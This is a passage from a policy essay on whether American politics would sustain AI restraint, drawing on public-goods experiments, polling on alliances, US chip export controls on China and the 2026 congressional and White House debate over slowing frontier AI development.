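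The gap is small, because only about half of the 1,254 respondents heard these arguments. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds, and most respondents said yes to everything. Hoff (2026), in *Americans are not giving up on NATO*, takes the same survey as evidence that Americans support the alliance but expect Europe to do its share.

### Students with tokens

Economists have studied fairness more directly by having people play games for money. In Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, 44 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A student who put in *g* tokens, when the whole group put in *G*, therefore ended up with

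20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

A student who put a token into the project got back only 0.4 tokens, so a selfish student would give nothing. But the group as a whole received 1.6 tokens for each one given. If all four students gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens. If only one did, that student ended with 8 and the other three with 28 each.

The experimenters asked each student to fill in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. In each group, one student's table then determined a real contribution, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. About half of the students gave more when the others gave more (conditional cooperators), and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did (free riders). In Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, 55% of a later group of students were conditional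 cooperators and 23% were free riders. Another 12% gave more as others did, but only up to a point.

When people play this kind of game repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. To see why, suppose that three players each give whatever the group's average was in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 16 tokens, the group's average is 12, so they give 12 in the next round. The average is then 9, and by the fifth round they are giving about 5. All three are still trying to be fair, but they give less each round because the average they match includes a free rider.

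Fischbacher and Gächter found that conditional cooperators tend to give somewhat less than they expect others to give, which would make contributions fall even without free riders. They conclude that a group can end up with almost nobody contributing even though most of its members aren't selfish.

### Can a student stand in for a state?

NATO has not followed this pattern. The United States has complained about its allies' contributions for more than fifty years and still pays. One reason is that a large ally can gain from buying defense alone, as Big Atlantis does in Olson and Zeckhauser's model. A student in the game who gives a token alone loses by it, because the token costs 1 and returns 0.4.

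Whether AI restraint is more like Big Atlantis's case or the students' depends on what Americans believe about the danger. In the earlier invented example, a public certain of the danger is in Big Atlantis's position, while a public that thinks there is a 30% chance of it loses by acting alone, as the students do. Conditional cooperation should matter mostly for the doubtful public, which is probably the more likely case before a disaster.

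Unequal stakes are another difference. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) gave players different returns from the shared project. On average, players' willingness to match others barely changed, but conditional cooperators reacted differently from one another, partly because they compared themselves with different members of the group. Americans could likewise disagree about whether Japan's fair share is the same sum the United States pays, the same share of national income, or a sum proportional to the danger Japan faces.

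The sums in the laboratory are also tiny. The students see exactly what everyone gave, while voters learn about allied contributions from politicians, who can count them however suits their case. States can also bargain and threaten, which the students cannot do.

The students are a better stand-in for voters than for states. If anything like half the electorate cares whether others contribute, a politician who tells those voters that allies are cheating could badly damage an enforcement campaign.

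### An active role, in general

Since 1974, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs has asked Americans whether the United States should take an active part in world affairs or stay out. In July 2025, 60% wanted an active part (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026). CFR's *Americans Actually Support U.S. Global Leadership* (2026) notes that this majority included Democrats, Republicans and independents. The Council also found 81% committed to defending allies and 74% in favor of keeping or increasing the American commitment to NATO (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026).

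This doesn't mean that 60% would act alone, since some may want an active role only alongside other countries. When pollsters have offered a choice between dominating, sharing leadership and staying out, sharing leadership has usually been the most popular answer. Many Americans think their government hasn't been doing that. In March 2026, most told Pew Research Center (2026) that the United States pays little or no attention to other countries' interests in its foreign policy. In 2002, three-quarters thought it took those interests into account.

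The Reagan Institute asks whether the United States should be more engaged and take the lead, or be less engaged and react to events. In June 2026, 61% of respondents wanted the country to take the lead, about 20 points more than in 2021 to 2023. Some of that rise may not be real. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the share choosing to lead rose from 42% to 54%, while the share saying "it depends" fell from 23% to 10% and the share wanting less engagement hardly moved. In May 2024 the institute also began publishing how strongly people held their views, so a change in the interview may have pushed undecided people to choose.

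In the same June survey, 65% agreed that the country would be better served by withdrawing from international affairs and focusing on problems at home. At least 26% must therefore have favored both taking the lead and withdrawing. A president couldn't use such loose answers to predict how long voters would support a particular campaign.

Respondents give firmer answers to questions about specific commitments, and the party gap varies by question. These June 2026 figures come from Reagan Institute (2026).

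| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should be more engaged and take the lead | 61% | 55% | 71% |
| Favorable view of NATO | 63% | 80% | 52% |
| Use force if a NATO ally is attacked | 72% | 76% | 71% |
| Taiwan's security matters to the US | 66% | 62% | 72% |

Fifty-six percent of Republicans also supported leaving NATO, so many of them would leave the alliance and still fight for its members. This looks like the sense of obligation that Tomz and Weeks found.

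The question most relevant to AI restraint was whether the United States should act decisively before threats grow or show restraint because acting can create bigger problems. Americans were split, with 46% favoring decisive action and 49% restraint. Decisive action had the support of 64% of Republicans, while 66% of Democrats wanted restraint. Americans would probably already be divided this way at the start of a preventive strike on an AI project.

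The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) found that support for engagement had slipped again after the midterms and that ratings of every ally in the survey had fallen, though a majority still wanted the United States to lead. But the Iran war may not have made people less willing to help allies. In a 2026 YouGov experiment, 66% of people who had just answered questions about Iran said that the United States should agree to help its allies, compared with 63% of those who had answered questions about Ukraine, a difference within the margin of error.

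### Do leaders follow the public?

All this evidence matters less if voters get their opinions from politicians, as Berinsky argues. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports four experiments on Americans' support for defending South Korea. When party wasn't mentioned, voters supported South Korea even at the risk of casualties or economic costs, though Republicans less so than Democrats. Messages that appealed strongly to party identity shifted opinion considerably. An administration that described allies as freeloaders could presumably do the same.

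There are signs of this outside experiments too. In a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Back NATO*, 47% of Republicans who identified mainly with the party said NATO brought at least moderate benefits to American security, compared with 22% of those who identified mainly as Trump supporters. Trump may have persuaded his supporters, or he may have attracted people who already disliked NATO.

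The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has found that public opinion often moves against the sitting president's policy. Support for an active role abroad reached new highs in 2017 and 2018, when Trump was trying to pull back. Over the year to June 2026, as Trump repeatedly used force abroad, support for taking the lead fell from 65% to 55% among Democrats and rose from 69% to 71% among Republicans. Democrats seem to have been reacting against the president both times. An enforcement campaign that began under one party could lose the other party's voters for the same reason, however many allies joined it.

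The best evidence that opinion limits leaders comes from Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and varied what they said about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and believed going against the public would hurt them politically. The researchers also asked Israeli and American voters to choose between imaginary parties or candidates, and found that positions on security mattered about as much as positions on the economy.

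That last result is hard to reconcile with what voters say about real elections. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2% named the Iran war as the issue most important to their vote, against 37% for inflation and the cost of living. Voters choosing between imaginary candidates read a short list that includes security, while in a real campaign they may hardly hear about it unless a war raises their bills. Israeli legislators may also be unusually attentive to security, since most Israelis do military service and live within range of their enemies.

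American foreign policy leaders are much keener on an active role than the public is. Busby, Tama and Monten (2026) surveyed 449 of them in government, Congress, think tanks, the media and universities for *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role*, and 93% wanted one. If such leaders ran an enforcement campaign, they might well continue it after public enthusiasm had faded. Maxey worries less about a fickle public than about leaders who misuse its consent or act without it. A president can borrow the money, keep the sabotage secret and avoid a vote in Congress, leaving most people with little idea that the campaign exists.

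## Chip export controls: AI restraint that American firms already pay for

For more than four years, the United States has restrained AI abroad by using export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Export controls are rules that require a government license to sell certain goods or services abroad. Most Americans probably couldn't describe the policy, which takes no troops and very little public money. American companies bear most of the cost, in lost sales.

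Officials' stated aim was to keep advanced chips from China's military, and many supporters of the controls also want American companies to stay ahead. Officials did not adopt the controls for fear that AI would escape human control, but the companies lose the same sales whatever the motive. The controls are therefore the best available evidence of how American politics handles the cost of limiting another country's AI.

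### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8, or 4,992. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, which included the A100.

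Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with a slower connection to other chips. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to pass. The test does not measure memory, however, and the H20's fast memory made it good at running trained AI models.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
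|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | License required since October 2022 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then license required |
| H200 | 15,800 | BIS presumed denial until January 2026, then decided case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | BIS presumes denial |

The last column matters as much as the scores. BIS rejects nearly all applications it reviews under a "presumption of denial", but it can approve as many as the administration likes when it reviews them case by case. A president can therefore loosen or tighten the controls by changing the review policy, without asking Congress.

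Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so an ordinary American export law would not cover them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American license for certain foreign-made goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, and a foreign company that ignored the rule could lose access to them.

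Enforcement is cheap, but it fails to stop many chips from being smuggled into China. In fiscal 2024 BIS had a budget of about $191 million for all its work, roughly what the Pentagon has spent on the Iran war each day. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

### The Netherlands and Japan

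Washington announced the rules on October 7, 2022, without waiting for its allies. They covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from helping China's advanced chip factories. Lam Research, a California equipment maker, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

American toolmakers' foreign competitors, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, could keep selling to China. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, an ally that contributes nothing only saves its money. An ally that stayed out of the chip controls would also have taken customers from American companies, and China would have got many of the machines anyway. Even American toolmakers that disliked the controls therefore had good reason to want the allies to adopt them.

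In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement, which they did not publish. That July, Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Dutch government did the same for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines. It had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration.

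The allies gave up less at first than one might expect, because Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy machines before the deadlines and bought many older models that needed no license. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The cost came later, with ASML now expecting China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). China also retaliated by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

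The October 2023 revision extended the American equipment controls from China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rules also burden South Korean companies. Samsung and SK hynix used to have standing permission to bring tools into their chip factories in China, but they now need a new American license every year, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

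Washington had a better threat here than it usually has against free riders. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls over foreign-made chip equipment but exempted countries with adequate controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan. An ally could write its own rules or have its companies be subject to American ones. Carrying out this threat would have tightened the restraint on China, whereas carrying out a threat to stop protecting an ally weakens the common effort.

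### The H20 chip, from ban to bargain

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia's shares fell about 7% in a day. The company wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later estimated that the decision cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the government about $3 billion in taxes.

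These are large sums, but Nvidia could afford them. Its revenue in the same quarter was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier. The war with Iran was costing American drivers as much as the write-down about every two weeks, by the rough estimate for August 2026.

China had answered Trump's tariffs by requiring licenses for exports of rare-earth magnets, which go into cars and weapons. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it had run short of magnets. American and Chinese officials then negotiated a truce, and in July the administration told Nvidia that it would approve H20 sales after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 limit "a negotiating chip", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said lifting it was part of the deal on magnets.

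In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids fees for processing export licenses.

The government got almost nothing from the arrangement. Nvidia hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter, and the government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. But Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth, which made the 15% share about $7.5 million.

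### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. BIS put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the main conditions, which are that exporters must have an independent American laboratory test the chips, check who the buyers are and who will use the chips remotely, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

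The government's share rose to 25%, and this time officials found a better way to collect it. The chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they would presumably owe a 25% tariff on entry. That makes the charge a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, even though the chips are then sent abroad.

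The administration later approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described by Nash (2026) in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Do lost sales fund Chinese rivals?

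Huang's case against the controls is that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from Huawei if they can't buy them from Nvidia. Huawei could then spend the money on better chips, while Nvidia would have less to spend on research. Chinese programmers would also write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei might eventually sell the chips and software together around the world. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that he was still making this case in December 2026.

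Some in the Trump administration agreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best ones.

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei lacks factories that can make advanced chips in quantity, because Dutch, Japanese and American controls keep the best machines out of China. They say money isn't the constraint, since the Chinese government subsidizes the industry heavily. If they are right, Huawei won't be able to replace lost Nvidia sales for some years, and Chinese AI companies will have less computing power in the meantime. China also set out to make its own chips well before 2022.

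The H20 episode helps the supporters' case somewhat. After Washington allowed sales of the chip again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, so Beijing was evidently willing to protect its own chipmakers even when Nvidia's products were for sale. Nvidia could answer that Beijing had learned from the ban not to depend on an American supplier.

Huang's argument is probably strongest for chips that China can nearly match and weakest for Blackwell, which it can't. Introl, a data center contractor, says the gap in computing power between the United States and China has widened under the controls. This suggests the controls are working for now, but it can't show how good Huawei's chips will be in ten years.

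### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that can't import chips may be able to use them in another country. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. American companies and allied governments protested, and that May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

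That announcement created confusion about what was still illegal. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether Chinese companies had been able to buy Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licenses since 2023 and still did. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* notes that, until further notice, data centers could keep using chips they might have received without a valid license.

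Renting was a bigger gap, because a Chinese AI company could pay to use chips in a Singaporean or Malaysian data center without bringing them into China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

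"Significant" means a total score of more than 12 million, in one data center or across several that work as a unit. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could still rent about 760 of them without triggering the rule. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of anything more powerful than 16 H100s. Data centers already above the new limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license.

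The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if they file monthly reports. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt too.

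In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. This suggests that Lutnick's department did not want the rule, or at least did not want the blame for it.

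### The scandal at Nvidia

The rule came out during a scandal over Huang, who had resigned earlier in November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Intelligence officials reportedly suspect she has connections to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and never gave her confidential information. Trump vouched for him, and he returned to the job eleven days after resigning.

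On December 3 Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties attacked him. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

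He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declines to appear on December 17.

### Three bills in the defense package

Congress had been trying to tighten the controls long before the scandal. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, backed the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defense policy bill.

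In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three new measures into the next defense bill. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Faisal describes the versions that negotiators had reached by early December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
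- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The MATCH Act would write the old threat to the Netherlands and Japan into law. Negotiators have already softened the bill. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require them to get American permission.

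Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Such lobbying became much harder after the scandal. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

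Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last holdout whose approval the negotiators needed. He first endorsed the measures on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, already supported all three. The House had passed its version of the defense bill mostly along party lines, but chip limits divide the parties much less. A separate House bill on remote access passed 369 to 22.

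The White House's position is harder to determine. Bessent's Treasury helped write the November rule, but on December 1 Trump was still playing down limits on Blackwell sales. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, Trump said of Huang, "We have to let him get back to business." Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of claiming to want to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit."

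American industry has never lobbied as one on chip export controls, because controls on China cost chipmakers money but may help American AI developers and cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, has long argued for strict controls on national security grounds, and it also competes with the Chinese companies that would get fewer chips.

Congress had not passed the defense bill by early December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because Trump wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for secure AI, saw as high as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain, which Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) interpreted as Trump keeping Huang at Nvidia while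 lawmakers got more control over chips.

### A cost that voters hardly see

The chip controls have lasted several years longer than the Iran war, and they survived a change of party in the White House. They have led to no protests and no visible damage at the polls. Congress tried to restrain a president who wanted to continue the Iran war, whereas members of both parties want to go further on chips than the president does. Their position is easy to understand, because a vote for tighter controls lets a member look tough on China while noticeably hurting almost no constituents.

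Chip companies notice the cost of the controls, and they hire lobbyists. Their lobbying has probably influenced which chips the controls cover, and it helped defeat the Gain AI Act, but it has not ended the controls. A scandal can weaken the lobbyists for a while, but senators may have forgotten the Megaspeed scandal by the time the proposed Blackwell ban could expire. That would be 18 months after it becomes law, around the middle of 2028.

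Chip controls can also hurt Americans outside the chip industry. When China withheld magnets in 2025, it hurt carmakers and their workers, and within months the administration dropped the H20 limit. The magnets may not have been decisive, because Lutnick and others also believed Nvidia's argument. But a rival that wants relief from AI restraint has reason to target goods that ordinary Americans buy in retaliation.

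That episode also shows how easily a government can trade restraint away. The administration lifted the H20 limit in exchange for magnets and then charged for the sales. A government that gets 25% of every sale has a reason to approve more of them. Such deals may be sensible if chips are one advantage among many in a long rivalry. Selling an exemption would make no sense if the purpose were to stop a project that might kill everyone, but a president who doubted the danger could be tempted to do it anyway. The AI Overwatch Act would make this harder by temporarily preventing the president from offering Blackwell chips in talks with China, whether about trade or AI.

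Congress's enthusiasm for chip controls may not extend to AI restraint in general. Scott and Warren both support all three chip bills. Scott opened the hearing by saying, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said at the same hearing that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". If restraint also meant limits on American AI companies, as it would under MIRI's treaty, Warren might still vote for it, but Scott's desire to win the race would give him a reason to vote against it.

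## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

Chip controls limit what China can build, but in September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies asked for limits on what Americans build as well. The dispute that followed is useful evidence of whether American politics would sustain AI restraint, because Americans would bear much of the cost of slowing down. For much of the fall, President Donald Trump seemed to want restraint for America's rivals but not for the United States.

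### From Doonbeg to Shenzhen

The first pressure came from inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development. On September 11, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds leading models, also agreed.

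Trump answered two days later at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. His main argument was that the United States was ahead of China in the AI race and should stay ahead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". When Amodei made the case on another occasion, Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax" and said that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). At the United Nations on September 22, he denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

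Trump's own officials were meanwhile discussing guardrails with China. The two governments had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They had held the first round by the time President Xi Jinping reached Washington in late September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On September 24 Trump still said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

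The next night the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's new name for it. The Chinese announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

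At the start of October, Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, a week after agreeing to the dialogue, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Trump changed direction again in November. On November 19 he met Xi at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to headlines that day, he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military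 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The two November statements are compatible if Trump objects to an international regulator but not to a bargain between two leaders. But the bargain contained very little. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) found that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds hardly any detail. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work.

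The administration has taken a more concrete step at home. In early December its task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, gave the developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, a system of approval before release. That is a long way from "hoax", and the auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had offered in September. But an auditor can check a model without slowing work on the next one. By December 5 Trump had accepted some oversight of American AI companies but had announced no limit on their speed.

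### Testing has Republican support, pausing has little

Congress did nothing about the dangers before the election. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on household electricity bills.

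Members wrote letters instead. Twenty-nine House Democrats asked for shared "red lines" with China and a crisis channel, and warned that neither country could manage some of the dangers alone (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Seventeen Democratic senators went further and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, asked for coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for anyone who uses AI to attack American infrastructure.

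By early December four serious proposals were on the table.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require a license before a company releases an advanced model |
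| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Have a new regulator evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Much the same, with fewer detailed requirements |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals the strongest and most comprehensive so far. They also note that none of the three bills that rely on a regulator would override stricter state laws, which they consider a remarkable political shift. Republicans have put their names to two of those bills. The bill that would stop development came from the left of the Democratic coalition, and even Steinhauser, who campaigns for secure AI, wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

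None of the four had become law. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) blames the delay on committees that all want to lead. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a new select committee with subpoena power, and John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to take up AI safety on their first day. The Democrats who take over in January will be more eager to legislate, but they will need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

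The bills are mainly about American developers. The Sanders–Casar bill would also direct the new department to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but it leaves open what the United States would do about a country that refused to sign.

### Should America wait for China?

The case for waiting is that a pause by the United States alone might achieve little. If a Chinese company could catch up within six months, as MIRI's researchers estimated, Americans would give up their lead and the world would face the same danger from a different country. A president who had already paused American development would also have less to offer Beijing in return for a Chinese pause.

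The senators therefore made the pause conditional on an agreement with technical checks, and compared the task to American–Soviet arms control. "Protecting American safety and leadership in AI will require international cooperation", they wrote in a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

But Beijing can reason the same way. If each government waits for the other, neither acts, and American safety policy depends on a Chinese decision. The senators saw this, since they also said that talks with China should not delay stronger safeguards at home, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. Casar objected more bluntly to companies that resist a mandatory pause unless there is a treaty. He said that letting firms make voluntary commitments based on their own appetite for risk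 "is not how this works in any other industry".

How much China's refusal matters depends largely on whether "restraint" means a pause or a safety test. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, China's refusal is a poor reason to skip tests and audits. It is a much better reason to hesitate over a pause of several years, which would use up America's lead however well it was designed.

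It is also unclear whether China would refuse. On November 16 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that one China analyst considers this the strongest such language in an outlet this authoritative, but adds that some readers may take it as the journal's opinion and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese officials may therefore be open to a deal on safety, but there is no sign yet of a deal on slowing AI.

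### Stopping first

Others argue that the United States could slow China by slowing itself, because Chinese companies get so much from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to collect such answers from its Claude models. Theft is another method. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that China has a clear path to competing at least until American labs drastically improve their security.

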